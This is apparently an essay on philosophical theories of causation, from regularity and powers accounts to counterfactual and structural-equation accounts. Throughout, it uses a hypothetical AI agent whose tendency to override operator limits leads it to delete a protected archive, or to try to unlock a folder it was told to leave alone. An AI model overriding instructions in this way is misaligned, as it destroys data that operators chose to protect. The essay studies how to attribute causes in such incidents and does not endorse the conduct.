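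In a real agent, urgent wording could be a cause because it becomes part of the input for the next command. In the invented case, the wording is assumed to have no such influence.

Mackie himself responded by adding a requirement of causal priority. As a first approximation, a cause is something a person could have used to prevent the effect. Silencing the hooters in Manchester would not have kept the Londoners at work, so those hooters do not count as a cause of the Londoners' leaving. Mackie later proposed instead that a cause was already fixed at some time when its effect was not, but he did not think this analysis succeeded.

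### Removing the redundant patterns

Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May found a way to exclude the hooters that uses only regularities. Mackie had required each set of conditions to contain nothing redundant. Graßhoff and May applied the same demand to the list of alternative sets. In the case of the urgent wording, the following regularity is true:

> D if and only if (U and not T) or P or L

We can drop the first alternative, "U and not T", because every deletion still involves either P or L. P has to stay in the list because the agent also deletes the archive when P and T hold without L, and neither of the other alternatives holds in that case. The shortest complete list is therefore "P or L", which doesn't include the urgent wording.

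This works only if the investigator considers P. If the records contain no session with both P and a deadline, "(U and not T) or L" matches every recorded deletion, and the urgent wording is mistaken for a cause. Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, stress that whether a regularity is redundant depends on which factors one considers. Baumgartner therefore requires a cause to stay on the list however many suitable factors one adds.

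Baumgartner also traces the route from cause to effect, which helps with the session in the fourth row of the table, where P and L both hold. Under Mackie's formula, both are causes of the deletion, but the instruction was gone from the context, so the agent had no limit to override. Adding "not L" to P's set would not help. It would be redundant, because A and P guarantee a deletion whether or not L holds.

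The remedy is to add the step in between. Let O mean that the agent overrides a limit that is in its context:

> O if and only if P and not L
>
> D if and only if (A and O) or (A and L)

P leads to the deletion only through O, and O did not happen in this session. Every link in the route from a cause to its effect must be present, so L was a cause and P was not. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome while a backup is available. Baumgartner (2007) also claims that the regularity theory easily handles cases of overdetermination, where two causes are each enough to produce the outcome, whereas these cases are difficult for counterfactual theories.

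### The dilemma for Baumgartner's theory

Regularity theorists want to reduce causation to non-causal facts, so they have to explain in non-causal terms why P causes the deletion and not the reverse. Graßhoff, May and Baumgartner derive the direction from the fact that an effect usually has several possible causes. P guarantees the deletion, but the deletion does not guarantee P, because L might have caused it. If the deletion had only one possible cause, each would guarantee the other and the regularity would have no direction. Baumgartner assumes that one can always break this symmetry by adding further causes.

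In a second paper from 2024, Andreas and Günther argue that this assumption conflicts with another one that Baumgartner needs. His theory requires a complete description to decide whether one particular event caused another. Leaving out O, for example, makes preemption by L look like overdetermination by L and P. But nobody can add factors to a complete description, so if it contains a link with only one cause and one effect, the theory cannot establish that link's direction. Baumgartner can assume the direction and give up the reduction, or he can drop completeness and lose reliable answers about particular cases.

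Andreas and Günther's own earlier theory has the same problem. In the second paper, they take the direction of each law-like statement as given, but they remain optimistic that someone will find a theory that avoids the dilemma.

De Souter finds a different fault in Baumgartner and Falk's 2023 version. In De Souter's example, A helps cause B, and A and B together help cause C. B and C each have other causes, so the example is complex enough for the theory to apply. Yet a different causal structure fits the same regularities. De Souter argues that adding a non-redundancy condition proposed by Jiji Zhang and Kun Zhang would exclude the wrong structure.

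These results are a more serious problem for the philosophical reduction than for an investigation, because an investigator already knows that training came before the session and that the weights affect the command, not the reverse. The need for a complete description is a bigger practical problem. An investigator who overlooks an intermediate step may count P as a cause when the missing instruction alone caused the outcome.

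### Whether the single case comes first

Some philosophers reject the search for a regularity because they think a singular causal claim doesn't need one. Psillos, in *Regularities and singular causation*, discusses one of them, C. J. Ducasse, a critic of Hume. Ducasse defined the cause of a particular change as the only other change that occurred in its immediate surroundings just before it. On this definition, one observed case can be enough to identify a cause. But the definition would exclude P, which did not change during the session, and would probably favour the last message the agent received.

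Elizabeth Anscombe attacked the link between causes and necessity in *Causality and determination* (1971). In her view, an effect derives from its cause, but this does not imply that the effect had to happen. Steward (2022) reconstructs her arguments in *What does causality have to do with necessity?*. Someone who catches a contagious disease after a single contact with a person who has it can know that the contact was the cause, without knowing whether everyone in the same position would have caught it.

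A follower of Mill would reply that the contact was only part of the cause, which also included the length of the meeting, the patient's age and the lack of a vaccination. Anscombe answered that it is a mere assumption that some such set of conditions always guarantees the illness. Steward thinks this may not settle the matter, because Anscombe allows that people can identify causes without fully understanding what causation is.

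Anscombe challenged the principle that if an effect occurs in one case but not in an apparently similar one, there must be a further relevant difference between them. She accepted it as a reasonable guide for research but denied that anyone can know in advance that it is true. The principle often holds for software. If the same agent with the same input deletes the archive in one run and leaves it intact in the next, the random numbers used in sampling are the obvious thing to check.

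More precisely, the dispute is over whether causal laws, together with all the non-causal facts about particular things, settle every singular causal claim. Michael Tooley discussed the thesis that they do, and Woodward (1990), in *Supervenience and Singular Causal Statements*, argues that it is false. In one of his cases, a sick person takes a drug that may cause recovery but could also recover spontaneously. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for the drug and 0.2 for spontaneous recovery, and the two processes act independently. The probability of recovery is then 0.5 + 0.2 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.6. If the patient recovers, the cause may have been the drug or the spontaneous process, and the laws and the fact of the recovery are the same either way.

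A defender of the thesis can reply that some further detail, such as the timing of the recovery, would always reveal which process was at work. Woodward admits that such details may exist even when they are hard to find, but he sees no reason to think that they always do. He also doubts that every singular causal claim needs a law behind it, since investigators can establish such claims without knowing a law, by showing that something is a possible cause of the event and then ruling out the other possible causes.

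### The legal test

Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This "but for" test fails if two campers' fires merge and burn down a cabin that either fire alone would have destroyed, because the cabin would still have burned if one camper had lit no fire.

The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on Hart and Honoré, developed a test from the regularity account that avoids this result. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were actually present. Each camper's fire forms a sufficient set with the dry timber and steady wind, and that set would not be sufficient without the fire, so both fires are causes.

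The set must also be sufficient according to a causal law, and its conditions must match the law's. For the archive, a causal law about overriding limits would require a limit in the context. If the instruction had already dropped out, that condition was not met and the law does not apply. P therefore fails the test in the session where both P and L hold. The philosopher Michael Strevens makes a similar argument for a version of Mackie's theory that also replaces plain sufficiency with causal sufficiency.

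Andreas and Günther object that Wright does not explain what makes a law causal, so it is unclear why "an agent that writes urgently with no deadline deletes the archive" should not count as a causal law. They also object to his rule that a cause of a cause is a cause. In an example from Hall, someone flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Under Wright's rule, flipping the switch caused the arrival. Similarly, if a warning message makes the agent use one script instead of another, and both scripts delete the archive, the warning would be a cause of the loss. Mackie's theory avoids this result because it does not automatically count a cause of a cause as a cause.

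### Checking a regularity in practice

To test P on the regularity account, an investigator first lists the conditions present in the session in which the agent deleted the archive and decides which to keep fixed. The investigator next looks for sessions with the same permission, task and instruction but with agents that lack P. If those agents also delete the archive, P is redundant and the claim that it caused the deletion fails. If they don't, the investigator has the pair of cases needed to support the claim. The investigator must then confirm from the log that the instruction was in the context when the agent issued the command.

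Rival explanations need the same scrutiny. Woodward points out that water could in theory freeze spontaneously, but nobody takes this explanation seriously if the water was in a freezer. An investigator can reasonably dismiss an unlucky draw in the same way only if agents without P almost never delete protected files. How often they do so depends on which sessions the investigator counts as similar.

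Some regularities are suspect even if they have no known exceptions. One warning sign is that two candidates always occur together in the records, as P and urgent wording would if no operator ever set a deadline. A session with a deadline but no P would separate them. Another is that the pattern disappears once someone records another factor, such as whether the instruction was still in the context. A third is that the investigator chose the categories after seeing the outcome, for example by counting a deletion as "forbidden" only if the agent had P.

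Cartwright doubts that exceptionless regularities are common outside specially arranged conditions, and an agent's server rarely provides such conditions. If an agent with P spares the archive, then under Kistler's rule about interfering factors the investigator should find the obstacle in the log, such as a backup tool that had locked the folder, before adding its absence to the list of conditions.

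## Showing that a causal power was exercised

An agent with P will sometimes leave a protected folder intact. This is an exception on the regularity account, and the investigator has to keep adding conditions until the pattern has no exceptions. The causal-powers account allows for it, because an agent can have a power that nothing triggers or that something else outweighs. For the same reason, finding P in the model proves little about why the archive was deleted. The investigator must also show that P acted during the session and that its action contributed to the deletion.

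In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), Cartwright argues at length for powers, which she calls capacities. Her argument starts from probabilities, and *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* sets out its steps.

### What to hold fixed

Suppose coffee drinkers get lung cancer more often than other people, but only because more of them smoke. To find out whether coffee causes cancer, a researcher has to compare smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers. Cartwright's condition CC extends this to all the other causes of the effect:

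> C causes E if and only if Pr(E, given C and K) > Pr(E, given not-C and K), for every K

Here "Pr" means probability, and each K specifies which of E's other causes are present and which are absent. C has to make E more likely among the cases that fit each K. Applying CC therefore requires knowing what the other causes are. Cartwright allows that some methods work without a full list, but she says their justification still rests on CC. She concludes that nobody can reduce general causal claims to regularities, because picking out the right regularities takes causal knowledge.

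CC also holds too much fixed. Suppose someone dials a friend's number, the phone rings, and the friend answers. The dialling caused the answering by making the phone ring. But the ringing is also a cause of the answering, so CC requires the researcher to hold it fixed. Say the friend answers 90% of the time when the phone rings and never when it is silent, whether or not this caller dialled. Dialling then doesn't raise the probability of an answer in either case, so by CC it does not cause the friend to answer.

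Leaving the ringing out of the comparison leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose a neighbour always calls when the caller does and gets through first. The friend then answers more often on evenings when the caller dials, even though the caller's dialling never makes the phone ring.

Cartwright's revised condition, CC*, still holds the other causes fixed, but it groups cases that C has altered according to how they would have been without C's influence. If the phone rang only because the caller dialled, that evening goes in the group of silent evenings. In this enlarged group, the friend answers 90% of the time when the call makes the phone ring and never when nobody dials, so dialling now counts as a cause. On evenings when the phone would have rung anyway, dialling makes no difference.

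To sort the evenings this way, the researcher has to know what made the phone ring each evening, which is a singular causal fact. Cartwright concludes from this that singular claims cannot be reduced to general ones, because people need some singular facts to establish the general claims.

An analyst can easily repeat the mistake with the ringing phone when reading an agent's logs. Suppose P leads the agent to write a plan for emptying the archive, and the plan leads to the command. An analyst who compares only sessions that contain such a plan will find similar deletion rates with and without P, and may wrongly conclude that P is harmless.

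### A pill that both causes and prevents thrombosis

Cartwright's main example is a contraceptive pill that affects the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein or artery, in two ways. It makes the body produce a chemical that can cause clots, and it prevents pregnancy, which can also cause them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two similar groups each contain 1,000 women. In the group without the pill, 400 become pregnant, and 40 of them get thrombosis. In the group with the pill, nobody becomes pregnant, but the pill's chemical gives 40 women thrombosis. The rate is 4% in both groups, so a trial would find no average effect. Yet the pill caused 40 cases of thrombosis and prevented about as many that pregnancy would have caused.

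The effects show up in the rates if the researcher sorts the women by what would have happened without the pill.

| Without the pill, the woman would have been | Women per 1,000 | Thrombosis without the pill | Thrombosis with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| pregnant | 400 | 40 (10%) | 16 (4%) |
| not pregnant | 600 | 0 | 24 (4%) |
| either | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) |

The pill lowers the risk of a clot for the women in the first row and raises it for those in the second. Even in the first row, it causes clots in 16 women. If the risks from pregnancy and from the chemical are independent, one or two of those 16 would have had a clot from pregnancy anyway. The pill still caused the clots those women actually had.

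Cartwright uses four groups because a woman's body might produce the chemical even without the pill. In that case, the pill adds no risk through the chemical, so it lowers the risk for women who would otherwise have become pregnant and leaves it unchanged for the others.

A critic can avoid singular facts in the telephone case by holding fixed only what was already true when the cause began, including whether someone else was also calling. This method fails for the pill, because the pregnancy and the chemical both come after the woman starts taking it. Averaged over all the women, the risk may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which effect is stronger.

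Another option, path analysis, is to trace each route from the pill to thrombosis and measure it separately. According to the commentary, this works for the pill but not if the two effects depend on each other. It also requires that a cause always work through the same, identifiable routes. Cartwright suspects that routes are this stable only in arranged settings such as laboratories. An agent's routes could well vary, since it might delete files directly in one session and write a script to delete them in another.

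Eells suggested tying each causal law to a population. Among women who don't become pregnant, for instance, thrombosis occurs in 0 of 600 who don't take the pill and 40 of 1,000 who do, so the law for this population is that pills cause thrombosis. Cartwright accepts that law. But Eells's proposal implies that pills don't also prevent thrombosis in this population, which she thinks is a mistake, because 400 of the 1,000 women on the pill avoided pregnancy only because of it, and about 40 of those 400 avoided a clot as a result. In her view, a rise in probability is a sign that some instances of C cause E, and other causal laws may hold in the same population without showing up in the rates.

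P could also have opposite effects in different sessions. It might make the agent delete the archive in some, but in others make it break a different limit first, for example by deleting protected system logs, which frees enough space that the agent never gets to the archive. Equal rates of archive deletion with and without P would therefore not rule out that P caused this deletion.

### What a single success shows

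On Cartwright's account, "aspirins relieve headaches" means that aspirins, because they are aspirins, have the capacity to relieve headaches. A single success is enough to show this, because an aspirin without that capacity could not have relieved the headache by virtue of being an aspirin.

This inference needs a strong premise, that the aspirin relieved the headache. The headache might have passed on its own, or the patient might have felt better after taking any tablet. The case counts as a success for aspirin only once such explanations are ruled out. In the same way, one test session in which P clearly led the agent to break a limit would show that the model has the power to do so. The session with the lost archive cannot serve as that proof, because the investigator is still trying to find out whether P acted there.

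Nor does one success show how often the power will act, so it cannot show that the model has a tendency to override limits.

Cartwright also expects a thing to keep its capacities from one situation to the next. She argues that if C raises the probability of E in one suitable test population, it should do so in all the others. Glennan (1997), in *Capacities, Universality, and Singularity*, objects that individuals can exercise their capacities only in certain contexts, so the link between capacities and CC fails. He agrees that laws ascribe capacities, but he holds that capacities belong to individuals and can usually be explained by the individual's structure. If he is right, tests on file-management tasks are weak evidence of what P does when the agent books flights.

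### The power, its contribution and the result

In *Causal Powers: Why Humeans Can't Even Be Instrumentalists*, Cartwright distinguishes having a power from exercising it, and both from the overall result. In her terms, a power's contribution is what exercising it adds to that result. In a simplified physics with only gravity and electric forces, for example, the earth's power to attract a speck of charged dust contributes an acceleration of GM/r² towards the earth, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the earth's mass and r is the distance to its centre. If an electric field contributes an equal upward acceleration, both powers are exercised but the dust's overall acceleration is zero.

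Cartwright argues that the sciences need to distinguish between having a power, exercising it, and the result. Hume denied that the first two differ, and other philosophers deny that the last two do. She argues this because many sciences use what she calls the analytic method, in which scientists first find out what a cause contributes when it acts alone, then use a rule to calculate the result when several causes act together. The first step would be pointless if a cause's contribution in isolation had no bearing on what it does alongside other causes.

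Causal contributions don't always combine by addition. Resistors, capacitors and inductors each contribute to the current in a circuit, but the current isn't the sum of their contributions. In an economic model Cartwright cites, the wage is a weighted average of an unemployed worker's income and the output per worker. With equal weights, an income of 40 and an output of 100 give a wage of 70, but nobody would look for two separate parts in that wage.

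To apply the method to P, an investigator could measure how often the agent deletes a protected folder that stands in the way of its task under four conditions: with P, with an urgent warning that the disk is nearly full, with both, and with neither. Suppose the odds of deletion are 1 to 1,000 with neither, 1 to 10 with P alone, and 1 to 200 with the warning alone. P then multiplies the odds by 100, and the warning multiplies them by 5. If the two contributions combine by multiplying the odds, both together should give odds of 1 to 2, a deletion rate of about 33%. A measured rate near 33% would support this rule. If the rate were 90%, the figures for each factor alone would be a poor guide to the session in which the agent lost the archive.

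### When causes do not combine neatly

Cartwright presents her capacities as closely related to what Mill called tendencies. Christoph Schmidt-Petri argues in *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (edited by Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens, 2008) that the two differ more than she suggests. Mill spoke of tendencies only where causes combine "mechanically". If one force pushes an object north and another pushes it east, the object ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. A stream tends to fill a reservoir and a drain tends to empty it, even when the two balance and the water level stays the same.

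Mill contrasted this with "chemical" combination, in which the joint result has no simple relation to what the parts do separately and people have to find it by experiment. On Schmidt-Petri's reading, Mill did not speak of tendencies in such cases; where he did speak of them, he wanted to state laws that would not become false whenever several causes acted at once, and did not mean that tendencies are real properties alongside the ordinary ones. Anscombe and Peter Geach had argued that Mill's talk of tendencies contradicted his official view that causation is only constant conjunction, and Cartwright agreed.

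Whatever Mill meant, the distinction limits what isolated tests can show. A neural network's outputs generally do not depend on its inputs by simple addition, so a tendency measured under one prompt may change under another. Cartwright allows for such changes, which she calls interactions. When an acid neutralises a base, their powers themselves change, rather than one merely outweighing the other. If the operator had added a warning about legal penalties to the prompt, the warning might have counteracted P while leaving it intact, or it might have stopped P from operating at all. The archive would have survived either way, so the investigator couldn't tell from its survival which had happened.

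Cartwright also uses interactions to argue that capacities are more than a convenient summary of regularities. Anyone who replaces "C has the capacity to cause E" with a list of regularities must exclude the cases in which an interaction has changed the capacity. In her view, nobody can say in general which cases those are without using the concept of a capacity.

### Evidence that a power acted

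Cartwright and Pemberton (2011), in *Aristotelian Powers*, describe evidence that can show a power at work. They use the same example as Glennan, a toilet, where pulling the chain turns a lever, which lifts a rod and opens a valve. They sort the evidence into three types:

- "That" evidence shows a regularity: the toilet flushes when someone pulls the chain.
- "What" evidence concerns the parts, their powers and how they are connected. For example, the rod can open the valve, and a bolt joins it to the lever.
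- "How" evidence concerns the process. It includes the order of events and signs that particular powers acted.

Someone who doubts that the chain opens the valve could attach a gauge to the rod. If the gauge registers about the expected stress just when the toilet flushes, this supports the claim that the rod pulled the valve open.

For a large language model, "that" evidence is the easiest to collect, since anyone with access can run the agent many times. The "what" evidence is poorer than a plumber's, because training sets the weights and no engineer has chosen each part for a job. "How" evidence bears most directly on the single case. It might include a log in which the agent mentions the limit and then looks for a way round it. Such a log is like the gauge only if the written reasoning reflects the process that led to the command. If the agent would have issued the same command whatever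 it had written, the text is poor evidence of that process.

The arrangement of the parts matters as well as their powers. Cartwright and Pemberton point out that a lever, a valve and a pulley lying in a heap will not flush a toilet. They use the term "nomological machine" for a stable arrangement of parts that, in suitable circumstances, produces a regularity. The agent with its tools, permissions and context may form such an arrangement, and the same model with a read-only tool would form a different arrangement.

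Some philosophers define a power by listing what would happen when it is combined with every possible set of partners. Cartwright and Pemberton object that such a list would be endless and would not clearly account for how the parts are arranged. On their view, a power has a single characteristic contribution. Investigators can then predict what will happen in a new situation from a few known contributions, if they also know how those contributions combine there.

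### Powers that do not guarantee their effects

Anjum and Mumford (2010), in *A Powerful Theory of Causation*, argue that a cause only disposes towards its effect, which is more than making the effect possible but less than making it necessary. On this view, a singular causal claim is true if something disposed towards the effect and succeeded, at least partially, in producing it.

In an example from Geach, a room contains a heater and a refrigeration unit. In an hour, the heater alone would bring the room to 25°C, and the refrigeration unit alone would bring it to 10°C. With both on, the room might reach 15°C. The heater has the same power and exercises it in the same way whether or not the refrigeration unit is on, but the room reaches 25°C only when the refrigeration unit is off.

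Anjum and Mumford represent powers as arrows that point towards or away from an effect, with longer arrows for stronger powers. The effect occurs when the combined arrows reach a threshold. Suppose the pressure to free disk space pushes towards deleting an archive with a strength of 4, P adds 3, and the operator's instruction pushes back with a strength of 5. The total is 2, so if the threshold is 1, the archive is deleted. Without P, the total is −1 and the archive survives. If P is present and the instruction has a strength of 8, P still contributes 3, but the total is again −1, so the archive survives.

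Their main argument against necessity is that something could have interfered. Someone strikes a dry match in the presence of oxygen, and it lights. A gust of wind could have stopped it from lighting even with all those conditions in place, so the conditions caused the flame but did not make it unavoidable.

An opponent could add "and there is no wind" to the conditions, and likewise rule out every other obstacle, but Anjum and Mumford see no reason to think that anyone could list them all. Stipulating that the conditions include everything relevant and that nothing else may be added doesn't help either. People test whether one thing guarantees another by asking whether the second would still follow if something else were added, and the stipulation rules out that test. Anjum and Mumford conclude that, strictly speaking, Mackie's INUS conditions do not exist, because no set of conditions is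 sufficient for its effect.

Software seems a harder case for Anjum and Mumford, because the same weights, input and random numbers should produce the same command if the computer works properly. They consider the possibility that the whole world is like this. If it is, they would say the effect was unavoidable because everything else was also fixed, not because this cause guaranteed it. P still doesn't guarantee a deletion, since a locked folder could have prevented it.

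For chancy causes, they propose a single arrow that points towards several outcomes. A fair coin has one power, directed equally at heads and tails, which explains why a long series of tosses is likely, but not certain, to have about as many of each. On this view, an agent's tendency to override limits is real in every session, including those in which the agent obeys them.

They also deny that absences are causes. When an unwatered plant dies, the dry air around it kills it, and people mention the missing water because water would have kept the plant alive. So if L is true, the agent's unopposed drive to free disk space produced the deletion, and the missing instruction was not a cause.

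### The Humean reply

A Humean can accept that scientists talk about powers and still deny that powers exist. On the best-system account, laws summarise facts that don't include powers, contributions or anything else that involves necessity or possibility.

Cartwright asks what would count as a law on this account in a toy world of charged masses. A physicist there can predict every acceleration correctly by adding the contributions of gravity and electricity. But the formulas for gravity and electricity describe separate contributions, and a Humean recognises only overall accelerations. The same arrangement of masses and charges might never occur twice, so there may be few regularities among overall accelerations to summarise. The most useful formulas in the toy world would then not count as laws.

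She then suggests that Humeans could instead treat the formulas as a calculating device, which need not be true as long as it predicts correctly. She argues that even this fails outside the toy world, because the device needs information about powers and interference as input. Her example is a pencil sharpener by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg, in which flying a kite lifts the door of a cage of moths and starts a chain of steps that sharpens the pencil. The machine works only if its pulleys have the power to lift the door. Nylon wheels and oiled slides are signs of that power, but a machine could have them and still jam, or work without them.

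A Humean can answer that a longer description of the pulleys, one that doesn't mention powers, would remove the doubt. Cartwright says she knows of no convincing argument that such a description always exists, which is weaker than showing that it sometimes doesn't. Her case is strongest as an account of what people need to know to make predictions, and an investigator can accept that account without deciding what the world ultimately contains.

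The philosopher Richard Corry has suggested a compromise, though he does not insist on it. If contributions are real, we may not need powers as well, because the features we take as signs of a power could lead directly to the contribution. Cartwright objects that this hides two steps, either of which can fail. The features may be present without the power, and the power may be present without making its contribution. Someone who reasons "this model failed a safety test, so its disregard for limits helped to delete the archive" skips both steps.

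### Powers of whole models

The philosopher Alexander Bird accepts arguments for powers in fundamental physics but says they don't justify belief in large-scale powers. Even if electric charge is a power, it doesn't follow that fragility is one, or that a trained model has a power to override limits.

Cartwright and Pemberton have a partial reply, because their argument rests on how useful powers are for understanding the way science makes and tests causal claims, not on fundamental physics. They apply the idea to kites and neurons as readily as to masses. They also hold that an arrangement of parts can have powers that none of its parts has. A cistern's power to flush, for example, comes into existence when someone puts the parts together.

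This reply works well for a cistern, since anyone who knows what the lever and the valve do can see how they produce a flush. For P, the investigator may know only that the model often overrides limits, not which parts of the network produce this behavior or how they combine. The same record might come from several unrelated weaknesses: the model might forget some limits, misread others, and override a few to finish the task. "P" would then name three different conditions, and the tests would not show which of them, if any, operated when the agent deleted the archive. Bird's objection is easier to answer if P leaves similar traces wherever it appears and if one change to the model removes it in all those cases.

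### Whether P acted in the session

The table shows four sessions in which the agent has P. In all of them, the operator told it at the start to leave the archive alone.

| What happens in the session | P exercised? | Archive deleted? |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is in the context and hinders the task, and P pushes the agent to override it | yes | yes |
| The same, but a backup tool has locked the folder | yes | no |
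| The limit has dropped out of the context | no | yes |
| The agent frees enough space from temporary files | no | no |

The model is the same in every row, so proving that it has P doesn't show which row describes the actual session. The final state of the server doesn't either, since the archive is lost in both the first and third rows. The second row contains the clearest evidence that P was exercised, even though nothing was lost. A log from such a session might show the agent trying to unlock the folder after acknowledging the limit.

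To place the real session in the first row, an investigator needs evidence that the model had P and that the limit was in its context. The investigator also needs evidence that the limit obstructed the task, since otherwise nothing would have triggered P, and that nothing stopped P from operating, as an interaction with another part of the prompt could. The investigator then has to look for other powers that favoured the same outcome, such as a tendency to treat old files as rubbish, and for signs of factors nobody has considered. Cartwright lists tasks like these among the achievements that make knowledge of powers useful in science.

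Even in the first row, the agent might have deleted the archive without P, because its habit of discarding old files may have been strong enough by itself to outweigh the instruction. On the powers account, P still contributed if it was exercised and helped to produce the deletion, just as the pill caused a clot in a woman who would otherwise have had one from pregnancy. In that case, a developer would be right to attribute the deletion partly to P, even though removing P would not have prevented it.

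When commands are sampled, it is harder to show that P produced a particular outcome than to show that P was exercised. Suppose again that P raised the probability of the fatal command from 0.1% to 30%. P was exercised, because it raised the probability, and it would have been exercised just as much if the agent had sampled a different command. But the agent had a 0.1% chance of issuing the fatal command without P, and Anjum and Mumford's arrows do not show whether this deletion came from that chance or from P's contribution.

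## Asking what would have happened without the property

On the counterfactual account, P caused the loss of the archive if the archive would have survived had the model lacked P. An investigator could try to test this by replaying the session without P, though the replay may turn out differently for reasons unrelated to P. P can also be a cause even if the archive would not have survived without it, because something else would have caused the same loss.

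### Dependence and chains of dependence

In 1973, David Lewis analysed "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. The sentence is true if some world in which neither event occurs is more like the actual world than any world in which e occurs without c. For the archive, the closest worlds without P have the same disk, instruction and permission. The archive is also lost in a world without P where a burglar steals the server that night, but that world differs more from the actual world, so it does not count against the claim.

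Lewis added chains of dependence to handle backup causes. Suppose a scheduler was going to delete the archive at midnight, but cancelled the job when the agent issued its own deletion command at 11:50. Without P, the agent would not have issued the command and the job would have run, so the loss does not depend on P. But by 11:55 the scheduler had cancelled the job, and the loss depended on the erasure then in progress. The erasure depended on the command, and the command depended on P, so the chain makes P a cause. This works only if we don't reason backwards from "no erasure at 11:55" to "no command at 11:50", and Lewis excluded such reasoning in ordinary cases.

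Now suppose the scheduler cancels nothing, and at midnight the job deletes the archive if it still exists. If something had stopped the agent's deletion at any stage, the job would have deleted the archive anyway, so the loss does not depend on any step in the chain. Philosophers call this late preemption, and on Lewis's 1973 analysis P is not a cause. A defender could reply that a loss at 11:55 and a loss at midnight are different events. But then a slow disk that delayed the erasure by a minute would also be a cause of the loss. The company also only cares that the archive was gone by morning.

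Defining causation by chains of dependence can also count too many things as causes. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives an arithmetical example. A switch determines whether X is 5 or −5, and Y is the absolute value of X. X depends on the switch and Y depends on X, but Y is 5 whichever way the switch is set. Hall's railway switch, which sends a train down one of two tracks that rejoin, has the same pattern.

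### Structural equations

Much later work on these cases uses structural causal models, which Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has a variable for each relevant fact and an equation that gives the variable's value from the values of others. In the midnight-job case, let D be 1 if the agent deletes the archive, J be 1 if the job deletes it, and Loss be 1 if it is gone in the morning. With the instruction in the context and everything else in the background fixed, the equations are:

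> D = P
>
> J = not D
>
> Loss = D or J

Unlike a regularity, an equation has a direction. To intervene on a variable, an investigator replaces its equation with a fixed value and recalculates the variables that depend on it. Setting D to 0 changes J to 1, but setting J to 1 does not change D. Setting the wording to "calm" does not change D either, so this method rules out the urgent wording, which Mackie's theory counted as a cause of the deletion. But the investigator has to know the directions beforehand, so the method does not reduce causation to something else.

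Joseph Halpern and Pearl used these models to define an actual cause, and Halpern published a modified version of the definition in 2015. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, state its three conditions. In words, the values of one or more variables are an actual cause of an outcome if:

A candidate cause is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. (AC1) The candidate cause's values and the outcome both actually occurred. (AC2) For some different setting of the candidate cause and some set W of other variables, the outcome does not occur when the candidate cause has that setting and every variable in W keeps its actual value. (AC3) No smaller part of the candidate cause meets AC1 and AC2.

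W can be empty, in which case AC2 is the simple test. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it can't be. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the simple test. But Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed, changing her gender gets her the loan and changing her credit does not, so her gender is the actual cause.

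### A job that would have deleted the archive anyway

The same method works for the midnight job.

| | P | D | J | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without P, with J held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simple test fails because, in the second row, the job deletes the archive when the agent doesn't. In the third row the archive survives, so AC2 holds with W containing only J. P is a single variable, so AC3 also holds, and P is an actual cause of the loss.

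The third row describes an odd night, in which the archive is still there at midnight and the job does not delete it. We consider it because the job actually deleted nothing. Holding J at 0 restricts the comparison to the route by which the archive was actually lost. J is not a cause, because the archive would still have been lost if the job had run.

Which row matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. If the company asks whether a model without P would have saved its archive, the second row shows that it would not have. If the company asks why the archive was lost, the third row shows that P was part of the reason. Reporting only that "the loss did not depend on P" would be accurate but could lead a reader to think the agent had behaved well.

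### Two conditions that are each enough

Overdetermination has no such asymmetry. Leave out the midnight job, and suppose that the agent deletes the archive if it has P or if the instruction has dropped out of the context:

> D = P or L

Suppose P and L are both 1. Setting just one of them to 0 does not prevent the archive's deletion, because the other is sufficient for it. Holding the other at its actual value does not change this, since that value is 1. Only setting both to 0 prevents the deletion. By AC2 and AC3, neither P nor L alone is an actual cause of the deletion, but the two together are.

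On Mackie's theory, by contrast, each is a cause by itself. An investigator who reports that "P and the missing instruction together caused the deletion" is correct on the modified definition, but most readers would take this to mean that both were needed, when either was enough.

Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility that makes this clearer. As Urbaniak and colleagues explain it, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. For P, the investigator has to change L, so k is 1 and the degree is one half. The degree for L is also one half. In the midnight-job case, J keeps its actual value, so k is 0 and the degree for P is 1.

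These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives the example of a classifier with four yes-or-no inputs. Changing the first input alone changes the classifier's answer, so its degree is 1. Changing the second changes the answer only if two other inputs change too, so its degree is 1/3. Bertossi uses a version of the definition that lets other variables differ from their actual values, so an input like the second still counts as an actual cause by itself. On that version, P and L would each be a cause of the deletion, as Mackie thought.

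### Which variables and which alternatives

The verdict that P and L caused the deletion together depends on leaving out a step. As before, let O mean that the agent overrides a limit that is in its context:

> O = P and not L
>
> D = O or L

With P and L both present, O is 0. Setting L to 0 while holding O at its actual value of 0 saves the archive, so L is an actual cause. Setting P to 0 never saves it, whatever the investigator holds fixed, because L alone leads to the deletion. Adding O has changed the verdict from "P and L together" to "L alone", although the session is the same. Adding O also corrected the verdict on the regularity account, but AC1 to AC3 do not require the investigator to include O.

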